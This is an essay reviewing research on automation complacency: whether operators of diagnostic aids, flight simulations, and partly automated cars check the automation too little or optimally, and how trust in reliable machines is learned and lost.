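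The burden of checking automation also falls on particular people. If a manager judges an employee by how quickly she answers the telephone, every check counts against her, though the manager may see no drawback to it. The instructions in the 1993 flight simulation did not specify how much a missed gauge fault mattered compared with a few seconds of poor tracking. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, quoted in Moray's 1980 report, wrote that payoffs in the laboratory are artificial and small, while in real work costs and benefits "may have enormous values" and operators often have to infer the detailed goals for themselves.

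The optimal rate depends so much on the costs that anyone who can choose them after seeing how often an operator looks can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the first illustration, with one failure in 100 hours, an operator who looks only every half hour is far below the optimal rate if an undetected failure costs 50 units per second, but eutactic if it costs 0.44. Dekker and Hollnagel complained that no evidence could count against a charge of complacency, and the same would be true of Moray's defence if the defender could choose the costs in this way.

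Researchers can avoid this by setting the costs before they measure how often operators look, and the estimates need not be very precise. If they overestimate the cost of a lasting failure by a factor of four, the interval they calculate between looks will be half the optimal one. They could not then fairly call an operator complacent for looking half as often as they had calculated she should, but they could if she looked a hundredth as often.

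## Whether real monitoring falls short of the optimum

In 2004 Bagheri and Jamieson set out to compare people's actual monitoring with an optimum, using the flight simulation from the 1993 experiments. They tracked people's eyes during the three tasks and calculated which division of attention would minimise the cost function from *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*.

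People who worked with constant, highly reliable automation monitored suboptimally, but they came closer to the optimum as the experiment went on. Bagheri and Jamieson thought this was inconsistent with complacency, which should make monitoring worse the longer the automation works well. The participants may simply have been learning how to divide their time among three unfamiliar tasks.

This is a good argument against complacency as a state that sets in gradually. It is weaker against Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, which covers anyone who monitors less than is optimal with visible results, including a beginner who hasn't yet learned how often to look. A high total cost also doesn't show whether people looked too often or too seldom, since either error raises it. The missed failures suggest that people looked too seldom, but Moray and Inagaki warned against that inference.

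The model also counts against those who defend the operator. Its best strategy did not depend on reliability, so people with a reliable routine had no more reason to neglect the gauges in this task than people with an unreliable one. Reliability can matter in other tasks. *Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018) modelled how people should search for information and make decisions when automation gives recommendations, and found that it made sense to adapt the strategy to how reliable the information was.

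Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eye movements of experienced air traffic controllers as they handled simulated traffic with and without an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to predict a conflict, controllers detected it less well than they did when working without the aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less with the aid than without it, a link the detection studies had lacked. But Metzger and Parasuraman used manual scanning as their baseline, and nobody had shown that manual scanning was optimal for a controller with an aid. The aid was supposed to take over some of the searching, so a controller who searched just as hard with it would have gained little.

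### Checking diagnoses in a simulated space cabin

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found a way to count checks without an eye tracker. Their 24 participants supervised a spacecraft's life-support system, in which a computer kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other quantities within limits. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor broke, an alarm came on, and an automated aid named the cause and suggested what to do. The participant then sent a repair order, which took a minute to carry out. If the order was wrong, the alarm stayed on. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

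Participants could check each diagnosis against readings from the tanks and valves. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer could log which ones each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. The researchers had determined in advance which readings were relevant to each fault. They judged participants to be more complacent if they opened a smaller share of the relevant readings. The normative standard was to open all of them, for which the researchers cited Moray and Inagaki.

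One group of participants had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the other had only heard that it might. The first group checked more thoroughly, but neither group checked everything. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it, and most of them had not verified it properly.

The figure was much higher in a second experiment that year. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reported that 74% of 23 engineering students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The students opened 60% of the relevant readings on average. During the first nine faults, when the aid was right every time, those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who followed it had opened 49%.

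These figures are evidence against part of the folk-model criticism, because the researchers measured checking before anything had gone wrong, and the students who checked less were the ones who later made errors.

The students were also selective about what they checked. About half of them had learned in training that the alarm could miss a fault. While no alarm was showing, this half opened about 19 readings a minute and the other half about 14. When the alarm first missed a fault in the experiment itself, 18% of the forewarned students overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others. But the forewarned students verified the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. They had evidence that the alarm could fail but none against the diagnoses, which had always been correct, so their selective checking is hard to describe as a general loss of vigilance.

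### Whether a rational strategy "can be ruled out"

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey used the first Berlin experiment to answer Moray and Inagaki. The experiment had a normative standard, which earlier work had lacked. The standard was complete verification of every diagnosis, and people fell short of it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that a rational strategy "can be ruled out" as the explanation. This follows only if completely verifying every diagnosis was the best thing to do.

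Some of that verification was probably unnecessary. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used the space cabin task again and separated the readings that were merely useful from those needed to confirm a diagnosis beyond doubt. Forty-two of their students worked with one of three versions of the aid, which diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly over two hours. The students opened fewer of the useful readings over time, but they kept opening about 93% of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues thought this could be seen as an "optimization of information sampling". A score based on all the relevant readings would have made the same students look increasingly complacent.

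Even a necessary check may not be worth making. Suppose that a complete check takes 15 seconds (an invented figure) and that only the last of 19 diagnoses is wrong. A student who checks them all delays the repairs by 285 seconds. A student who checks none loses one minute on a repair that doesn't work, then sees that the alarm is still on. Both students have to find the last fault by hand. If delay is all that matters, checking every diagnosis is worthwhile only when more than a quarter of them are wrong. By that standard, the students in the 2012 study, who made more than nine-tenths of the necessary checks, look sceptical.

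On a real spacecraft, where a wrong repair could suffocate the crew, a few minutes of checking would be well worth the delay. But these students worked on a simulation in a Berlin laboratory and received €70 for completing the study. The best amount of checking depends on whether they were supposed to behave like astronauts or like people doing a computer task as efficiently as they could.

An incomplete check can also be sensible, if the first reading would expose most wrong diagnoses and the last would add little. For the hardest faults, a full check meant opening readings and also intervening in the system to see how it responded. Students whose aid carried out the repairs itself tended to skip these interventions. The interventions were the most laborious step, but saving effort does not seem to explain the difference, because students with the other two versions of the aid faced the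 same work and skipped less of it. Manzey and colleagues suggested that students with the most automated aid, who never had to operate the controls after sending a repair order, may have carried that habit over into checking.

The experimenters could have replied more simply that they had told participants the aid was not perfect and had explicitly warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Anyone who didn't check was doing less than she had been asked to do, which is enough to count as complacency under Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, because it accepts standards other than the optimum. Operators have some reason to obey such an instruction even when the checks look pointless, because whoever wrote it may know of dangers that they don't. But being told to check doesn't make checking optimal. The participants had also been told to record the carbon dioxide level on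 the minute and to click on the icon as fast as possible, and checking took time from both tasks.

"Ruled out" is therefore too strong. The Berlin experiments show that many participants checked less than they were told to, but not whether they would have done better by following the instructions.

There is a better argument that some students missed the optimum. In the second experiment of 2008, everyone faced the same faults for the same pay, yet the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had been opening nearly twice as many of the relevant readings as those who followed it. Unless checking was much easier for some students than for others, or the amount of checking hardly mattered, the first group checked too much or the second checked too little. Deciding which would require weighing the effort of checking against the harm of a wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters had not set a value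 for either.

The optimum is easier to calculate when a person only has to combine an aid's advice with her own impression of a signal. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people a task of this kind with aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the two more reliable aids improved performance. Earlier experiments had found that people with such an aid fell well short of the optimum. However, that shortfall is in how people use advice, and it is little evidence of how often they look. A person can also fall short by giving a good aid too little weight, which is the opposite of complacency.

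### Looking without seeing

After two hours of correct diagnoses in the 2012 experiment, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially obscure. Seven of the 18 had skipped necessary checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid's diagnosis.

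These eleven students looked at everything required, so a rule about how often to look cannot explain their failure. The log shows that while the aid was right, students who later caught its mistake and those who did not spent about the same time on each reading. When the readings contradicted the diagnosis, those who caught the mistake slowed down, while the others kept to their usual pace, apparently because they had noticed nothing odd.

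Manzey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had skipped checks and five had made them all. Only one of those five could report that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, and he gave no clear reason for following the aid anyway. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

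Three of the four people said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. The wrong diagnosis implied a normal flow, so they seem to have reported what they expected to find, though four people are a small sample on which to base a theory. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found something similar in 2001 when they studied professional aircrews in a simulator. After a false warning of an engine fire, some pilots remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. A memory test cannot fully distinguish people who never took in a reading from people who took it in and then misremembered it. However, the students' pace in the first experiment did not change, which favours the explanation that people never took in the reading.

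Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) laid the engine gauges in a flight simulation over the window where participants did the steering task, so that participants could hardly avoid looking towards them. They still monitored the automation poorly. This goes further than the earlier experiment by Singh and colleagues, who moved the gauges to the centre of the screen but left participants able to look away from them at the steering task. The result is suggestive rather than decisive, because participants looking at the right window were not necessarily looking at the right gauge. But Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked pilots' eyes in a simulator and found that some looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode yet still made errors about the mode.

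The usual formulas for an optimal monitoring rate assume that each look reveals whatever is there to be seen. If people take in less from each look as the automation keeps being right, an operator can look at exactly the optimal rate and still monitor badly, and telling her to look more often may only produce more looks of the same kind. Whether she is complacent then depends on how complacency is defined. Parasuraman and Manzey's definition refers to how often a person monitors, so the eleven students fall outside it, although Manzey's own team classed their lapse as a form of automation bias that comes from withdrawing attention.

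It also changes how we should interpret the 21% and 74% figures. A checklist or a log of clicks would have identified most of the people counted in those figures before the aid failed, but in the 2012 experiment it would have missed 11 of the 18 people who went wrong.

### Where the freed attention goes

Adaptive reliance makes sense only if people do something useful with the attention it frees. Mosier and colleagues found that crews did not perform better on other tasks with the attention they saved by relying on automation. If that is typical, crews could have checked the automation more with little loss on other tasks, so the optimal amount of checking was higher than the amount they did.

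The space cabin results are less gloomy. Students with the most automated aid immediately became better at recording the carbon dioxide level on time. Students with the other two versions improved more slowly, and those without an aid hardly improved at all. The most automated group also accepted diagnoses faster, in about 21 seconds instead of 28. But their aid also did the repair work that the others left to the student, which would free attention however carefully anyone checked. The better recording therefore doesn't show that the time saved on checking went into the carbon dioxide task, which would have supported Moray's side. Students also didn't get faster at clicking on the icon.

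People supervising automation can also stop thinking about the task altogether. In *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) asked six volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory to guide a drone around obstacles on a radar screen for 45 minutes, and on another day to supervise a computer doing the same task. When supervising, they pressed a button to acknowledge each manoeuvre, which kept their hands as busy as when they guided the drone themselves. About every two minutes, they answered a questionnaire on what they had been thinking about.

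In the first half of the session, the volunteers reported mind wandering in a median of 40% of their reports, whether they steered the drone themselves or supervised the computer. In the second half, the median was still 40% when they steered but rose to 80% when they supervised. Gouraud and colleagues suggested that people needed about half an hour to learn that the automation was dependable and then gave it less attention.

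The study had only six participants, and its statistics make the result look firmer than it is. The researchers reported a probability of 0.002 that chance alone would produce so large a difference in the second half. With one pair of scores per person, the test they used cannot give a value below about 0.03, so they must have counted several stretches of the same person's session as separate evidence. They also cite a cockpit study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, who found no significant relationship between the level of automation and how often pilots' minds wandered. Mind wandering depended instead on whether the pilots were interacting with the aircraft and its surroundings or just watching while everything seemed under control.

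If the finding holds up, it describes the situation in which the optimal-observer argument does least to justify people's behaviour. Apart from the questionnaire, the volunteers had no second task to look at, so they would have lost almost nothing by watching the drone, and the computer did make a mistake that they were supposed to catch. On the other hand, people often don't notice that their minds are wandering. An operator may have good or bad reasons for checking the gauges every thirty seconds, but it is odd to ask whether a strategy was rational when someone drifted into thinking about dinner without choosing one.

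## Reliance learned from experience

Gouraud and colleagues thought their volunteers needed about half an hour to learn that the drone's automation was dependable. Adaptive reliance depends on such learning, so an operator should check less only as experience shows her that the automation is reliable, and check more when it begins to fail. Researchers can test whether people do this without first calculating the optimal rate of checking.

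### Calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. People who trust automation more than its capabilities warrant tend to misuse it, while those who trust it too little tend to reject it, as operators in some paper mills did with automated controllers that could have helped them.

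Trust can also have poor resolution, Lee and See's term for trusting a 70% reliable aid almost as much as a 99% reliable one. They also want trust to be specific to the right function and the right moment. The Berlin students who had learned to doubt their alarm but not the aid's diagnoses had this kind of specific trust.

Calibration is hard to measure because people usually rate their trust on a scale, such as one to ten, and a rating of eight does not mean they think the machine is right 80% of the time. An experimenter can see whether trust rises and falls with reliability, but cannot easily tell whether it is at the right level. Calibrated trust also does not determine how often people should check the machine. If two people know that an aid is right 99% of the time, the one who uses it to choose drug doses should still check it more often than the one who uses it to sort holiday photographs.

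People's reported trust is also an uncertain guide to how they monitor. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As the system became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. Higher reliability could have caused both effects separately, since rare failures are harder to catch even for someone with no opinion of the machine, so the result doesn't show that trust caused the poorer monitoring. Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), has better evidence because it compares individuals. He reported that people who expressed more trust and confidence in automation, and used it more often, were worse monitors overall.

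Other results suggest the opposite. Lee and See cite the 1993 experiment in which Singh and colleagues first tried their complacency questionnaire. When the automation's reliability was constant, people with high complacency potential caught 53.4% of its failures and people with low potential caught only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine. But the 24 participants were divided by score and by type of automation, so each group probably had only about six people. In 2015 Stephanie Merritt and colleagues found that people whose trust followed an aid's changing reliability more closely were hardly any better at catching its failures.

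### What a clean record shows

Most people who use a very reliable machine have never seen it fail, so they have to decide how far to trust it on the basis of successes alone. Suppose it fails on a share *p* of uses, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean record is the solution of

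(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

which is approximately *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

After 1,000 uses without a failure, an operator can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, or 1 in 333. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, about 90% of users will see no failure in their first 1,000 uses, but 37% will still see none if the rate is ten times higher. An operator would need 30,000 uses without a failure to be as confident, from her own experience, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

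Personal experience of rare failures will mislead almost everybody, even people who learn from it perfectly. If 100 people each use the better machine 1,000 times, none of them can observe its true failure rate of 1 in 10,000. About 90 see no failures and may think it never fails. Most of the other ten see exactly one, which suggests a rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times too high.

Learning from experience may help reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* states that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of error. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, perhaps because they expect perfection and react strongly to mistakes. An operator who has never seen an error and one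 who has just seen a few may both be drawing natural conclusions from their experience.

A pilot who flies 20,000 hours in her career has about a 1 in 500 chance of ever meeting a failure that occurs once in 10 million hours. If she never meets one, her record shows only that failures are rarer than about one in 6,700 hours. If she trusts the system more than that, she must be relying on something else, such as the maker's tests or the records of a whole fleet. This is reasonable, since Lee and See note that trust can rest on how a machine works and what its designers intended, as well as on its past performance.

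### Reasonable and optimal checking

Moray's optimum depends on the true failure rate, which an operator seldom knows. For failures that do damage until someone notices them, she does best to use the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If every rate from zero to one seemed equally likely to her at first, that average would be 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* uses without a failure, or about 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 uses.

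Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The best rate of looking rises with the square root of the failure rate, so she will look about three times as often as someone who knew the true rate. Her total loss from looking and from undetected failures will be about 74% above the minimum. She is sceptical, in Moray's sense, relative to the true rate, but she has not acted unreasonably, because her experience gave her no evidence that she could look less often.

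An operator can also be right by luck. When failures have to be caught by a deadline, the best strategy with a sufficiently reliable machine is never to check it. Someone who stops checking after 1,000 uses without a failure may therefore be following the best strategy for his machine, even though those uses didn't justify assuming it was that reliable. He would have counted as complacent under NASA's old coding manual, where the test was whether his assumption was unjustified, but not under Moray's definition, where the only test is whether he checked less often than was optimal.

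The rule of three also assumes that the operator would have noticed a failure. If failures can be detected only by checking, she learns nothing from the uses she did not check. Suppose she checks each of her first 100 uses and then one in ten of the next 900. She may feel that the machine has worked 1,000 times, but she has seen it work only 190 times, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.6% instead of 0.3%. She may also have to start counting again after a repair or a software change.

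### How trust falls and recovers

In their second space cabin experiment, Manzey and colleagues studied how a failure affects trust and checking. The 88 students worked with the most automated version of the aid. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the very start. Everyone then received either five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

Some of the students who received twenty correct diagnoses from the aid had also seen it fail early on. Their trust fell sharply after that failure and was still low after five correct diagnoses. Manzey's team estimated that about twenty correct diagnoses were needed to offset one mistake. When the aid failed again at the end, trust dropped, but by less than the first time.

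Someone who learned only from the evidence would also recover slowly after a failure, so slow recovery isn't necessarily a grudge. By the reasoning above, a person who starts with no idea of an aid's error rate and sees 20 correct diagnoses should estimate the rate at 1 in 22. One wrong diagnosis raises her estimate to 2 in 23, and she needs 21 more correct ones to return it to 1 in 22. The match with Manzey's figure is partly luck, since his students met the failure first, after a training session with the aid. But the calculation shows that a single failure should count for much more than a single success when failures are rare.

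Lee and See describe trust as having inertia, so that it changes gradually when a machine gets better or worse. In the simplest version of this idea, trust *T* moves towards the level *T*\* that the machine's current performance supports, at a speed proportional to the distance left:

d*T*/d*t* = (*T*\* − *T*)/*τ*.

The time constant *τ* measures how slowly trust adjusts. In experiments that Lee and Moray published in 1994, a model of this general type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on the automation. The equation gives experiences less weight as they age, which would discard useful evidence if a machine's reliability never changed but is sensible if it might. With a single time constant, however, trust would recover as fast as it fell.

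Some changes in trust are harder to defend as learning. In an experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people looked at a series of images and later had to pick out the ones they had seen. On each of forty trials they chose an image, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and rated their trust. When the aid was wrong, people lost more trust if their final answer was also wrong. The aid's mistake was equally strong evidence that it was unreliable either way, so someone simply estimating how often it erred should have lost the same amount of trust.

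They also lost more trust in an aid that was wrong when they had been right on their own, though the difference was marginal. This reaction is easier to justify, because an aid that fails on questions its user can already answer is less useful than one that fails only on questions the user would also get wrong.

### The first failure

Researchers often suspect that people are most likely to miss a machine's first failure, because afterwards they know it can fail. Manzey's experiment tests this fairly well, because the last wrong diagnosis came after the same number of correct ones whether or not the student had met an earlier mistake. Of the 44 students for whom it was the first failure, nine (20.4%) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 (4.5%) for whom it was the second. The comparison depends on only eleven errors, but the difference is large and agrees with the earlier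 Berlin finding that people who had seen the aid fail in training checked it more.

In the 1993 flight simulation, by contrast, people with constant automation faced between twenty and seventy failures over two hours and were still missing most of them at the end. Bailey and Scerbo tested whether people could catch a single automation failure over three sessions, and found that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system.

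Differences between the tasks may explain this disagreement. In the space cabin, the alarm stayed on after a wrong repair, so even students who had missed the aid's mistake found out about it. In the flight simulation, participants never found out about the faults they had missed, so those faults could not make them more careful.

For the same reason, operators learn more from a false alarm than from a miss. *Near-Perfect Automation* describes an experiment in which 73 people supervised three automated search feeds for forty minutes. The automation made two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. 34% of the participants caught the miss, and 67% caught the false alarm. Their trust in the system can hardly explain this difference, because the same people supervised the same feeds. An alarm prompts the operator to look at the right place, but there is no such prompt when the automation misses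 a target.

### Learned carelessness

In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, two feedback loops affect complacency. When the automation works well, the operator trusts it more and checks it less. Checking less usually saves her effort without any apparent harm, so she checks even less the next time. Other researchers have called a similar process "learned carelessness". When the automation fails, she trusts it less and checks it more, and Manzey's team expected this effect to be the stronger of the two.

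The results from the 88 students are good evidence that failures make people more careful. Students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify later diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. They kept checking this carefully even after their trust had recovered, so the experimenters would have misjudged how carefully they were checking if they had relied on the trust ratings.

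There was much less sign of learned carelessness. Students who had seen no failures came to trust the aid more over the first three half-hour blocks, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not change significantly. They also did not become more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Six of 22 did so after five correct diagnoses (27%), and three of 22 after twenty (14%). These numbers are too small to show that people became more careful, but they do not support the idea that every success made them more careless. Two hours may also be too short for a habit that takes months or years to develop at work.

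Even if the loop operates as Parasuraman and Manzey describe, it is not obviously different from ordinary learning. A sensible person checks a machine less after it has worked well many times. Early checks are also more useful than later ones because they can guide every decision that follows, so we would expect an efficient learner to check gradually less.

The difference lies in what the operator counts as a success. If she checks less, she will notice fewer failures, and if she treats each uneventful use as more evidence of reliability, her trust will grow whether or not the machine is reliable. Lee and See write that operators may monitor highly trusted automation less, so their trust may continue to grow despite occasional faults. On the *Royal Majesty*, every hour that the officers copied the GPS position onto the chart without comparing it with the Loran-C may have felt like an hour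 in which the GPS was right. Distrust can also sustain itself, because people who switch a machine off cannot see that it has improved.

An operator who remembered which uses she had checked would avoid this error. She might still check rarely if the stakes were low or she was busy, but her confidence would not keep growing after she stopped checking.

### Practice, incentives and a second pair of eyes

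If people miss failures because they choose to attend to other things, changing the rewards should change how they monitor. If they miss failures because they cannot keep their attention on a machine that is nearly always right, new rewards should have less effect, and changing the work should have more. Researchers have tried both kinds of intervention.

Extra practice does not help much. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice could not overcome complacency, and Bailey and Scerbo's participants monitored worse with experience. These findings are evidence against the idea that people miss failures mainly because the tasks are unfamiliar, though the participants whom Bagheri and Jamieson tracked did come closer to the optimum with time. The findings do not show whether people check rarely by choice or because their attention is limited, since practice would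 not help in either case. It gives people who have chosen to check rarely no reason to check more often, and it prolongs the uneventful monitoring during which attention fades.

In variable-priority training, trainees concentrate on one task for a while and then on another, instead of giving all tasks equal weight throughout. This teaches them how shifting their attention affects their performance on each task. In 2000 Ulla Metzger and colleagues reported that this training improved people's monitoring when they later supervised automation. If so, some of the usual shortfall comes from not knowing how to divide attention well. That counts against both the view that people were already dividing it in the best possible way and the view that they had reached a fixed limit.

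The clearest evidence that people respond to incentives comes from a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who told some students in a simple flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Students held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable for either. People who were unable to pay more attention could not have improved in this way.

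However, the result does not show that the other students had been monitoring too little. Having to explain mistakes to an experimenter gives students a stronger reason to avoid them, which raises the optimal rate of checking. Both groups may therefore have checked at the right rate for their circumstances. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no difference, perhaps because they already thought they were. Pilots who reported feeling more accountable did check the automation more.

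In 2001 Mosier and colleagues tested whether briefing professional pilots about automation bias, or adding a second pilot, would reduce errors, and found that neither did. The briefing included an instruction to verify automated information, but it did not change what the pilots stood to gain or lose by verifying it, and they presumably knew already that automation can be wrong. In a similar experiment, such training gave students some benefit. They made fewer commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, but not fewer omission errors. That is understandable, because when an alarm fails to sound, nothing prompts a person to check.

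It is more surprising that adding a second pilot did not help. If each of two people independently caught 60% of the automation's failures, together they would catch 84%. The two pilots must therefore have tended to miss the same failures, or each must have watched less because the other was there. Watching less could be an adaptive choice, since a competent colleague is one more reason to attend to other things. But if both pilots reason like this, neither may be watching. They could also both have looked at the same instrument without taking in what it showed, and having a second person there would do little to prevent that.

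### Giving the task back

Another remedy is to return the automated task to the operator for a while. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people do the three tasks of the flight simulation with an automated engine monitor, but had some of them monitor the gauges by hand for ten minutes in the middle. According to Lee and See, this substantially improved how well they detected failures after the automation resumed.

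This is difficult to explain as a response to incentives. The ten minutes of manual control did not make the automation less reliable or a missed fault more serious, so the optimal rate of checking should have been the same before and after. The manual period may have given the operators useful evidence by reminding them how often engine faults occurred, which would make the change rational. It is at least as likely that, having just searched the gauges, they were still in the habit of looking at them or could recognise a fault more quickly.

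Handing back a different task may not have the same effect. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, forty students tracked a target, managed resources and monitored an automated system for failures. For half of them, a computer switched the tracking task between manual and automatic based on electrical brain signals that indicated how engaged they were. Each of the others received the same schedule of switches as one of these students, regardless of their own brain activity. Matching the switches to the student's own engagement did not significantly improve performance on any of the tasks, including detecting failures.

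In a second experiment, students pressed a button to automate the tracking for ten seconds at a time. Deciding when to use automation is an extra task, and these students managed resources worse and reported a higher workload than students who received the same switches to automation without having to ask for them.

Army pilots, however, seem to have benefited from choosing whether to hand over a task to automation. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 of them do several flight-related tasks at once while a computer estimated their workload and could take over a task. In some sessions the pilots made that choice, and in others the computer took over automatically. The researchers also varied whether the display explained what the automation was doing and why.

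Lee and See recommended showing operators how automation works so that they could trust it appropriately. In the Army trial, the explanations did not significantly increase pilots' trust, but they did raise workload and make the pilots worse at monitoring the system. The pilots did best when the automation required their consent and showed them less information. Reading an explanation takes attention that a busy pilot could have spent on something else.

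When the pilots could choose, they also spent less time watching a task after handing it over. Vogl and colleagues describe this as less "over-monitoring" and better calibrated reliance, but a researcher looking for complacency might have recorded it as a warning sign. Deciding between these descriptions would require knowing how many of the automation's failures the extra monitoring would have caught, and what the pilots accomplished with the time they saved.

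## Monitoring driver assistance and AI systems

Sensible reliance is just as hard to tell from neglect when people drive partly automated cars or use AI systems at work, but these systems record much that earlier researchers had to infer. Some cars log where the driver is looking, and coding tools log each action the user approves. Researchers can use these records to see how closely people monitored before anything went wrong, but can seldom tell from them how much monitoring would have been enough. The records also often omit failures that nobody noticed.

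### Four weeks with a car that steers

In partial driving automation, the car controls its speed and steering while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent 29 Boston-area drivers a Volvo with one such system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks. Cameras recorded how often they ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or used the car's controls on highways. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. The table gives the percentage of driving time spent on these activities.

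| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 7.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. People learning to rely on a machine might well behave this way. Group C was doing something other than driving about a third of the time from the start. Its members had newer software, did more highway driving and had received training that stressed the system's benefits, so the study cannot show which of these differences mattered.

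The steep rises are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about 36 minutes, and nearly all their distraction was eating, grooming and similar activities, so a few long snacks could account for it. Group A's rise was not statistically significant. Group C's figures are more reliable because they are based on about 26 hours of Pilot Assist use, although the group's difference from manual driving was significant only in the first two weeks.

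A driver who is doing something else is not necessarily looking away from the road. The researchers counted holding a phone as a distraction, and group C's drivers held one for 9% of their driving time. They measured behaviour separately from crashes, which is an improvement on counting missed failures. But they compared this behaviour with manual driving, and nobody has shown that manual drivers pay the right amount of attention, or that a car that steers itself needs as much.

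### Longer glances as an optimal strategy

Drivers who look away longer when the car is steering may be adapting sensibly. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, built a computer model of a driver who must also find items on a touchscreen. While the simulated driver looks at the screen, its estimate of the car's position grows less certain. It learns by trial and error when to look back, to maximise its total reward for driving safely and finishing the search. Lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, makes this uncertainty less risky, so the simulated driver takes longer glances at the screen.

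The researchers compared these predictions with 27,676 episodes of touchscreen use on 7,511 trips in Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. As predicted, drivers looked at the screen for longer with lane centring on and for less time at higher speeds. The model somewhat overestimated their glances with lane centring and underestimated them without it. By the model's standard, the drivers changed their behaviour too little when the automation was on.

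This is good evidence for Moray's view that people adjust how often they look according to what the machine can do, but poor evidence that the adjustment was safe. Jokinen and colleagues deny that their theory shows multitasking at the wheel to be rational or safe in itself. The optimum depends on the weight given to safe driving compared with finishing the search, which the researchers tuned. Their model also covers steering and speed but not hazard perception, so the simulated driver can drift off the road but never has to notice a stationary car.

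### What attention reminders taught drivers

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and had not used its Autopilot or a similar system before the study. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention by detecting force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed an icon and a flashing blue light, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

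Between the first week and the fourth, first-level reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel sooner after an alert ended. They had learned how long they could ignore the system and how to stop its alerts. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), its president, David Harkey, said that drivers trained to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" would do just that.

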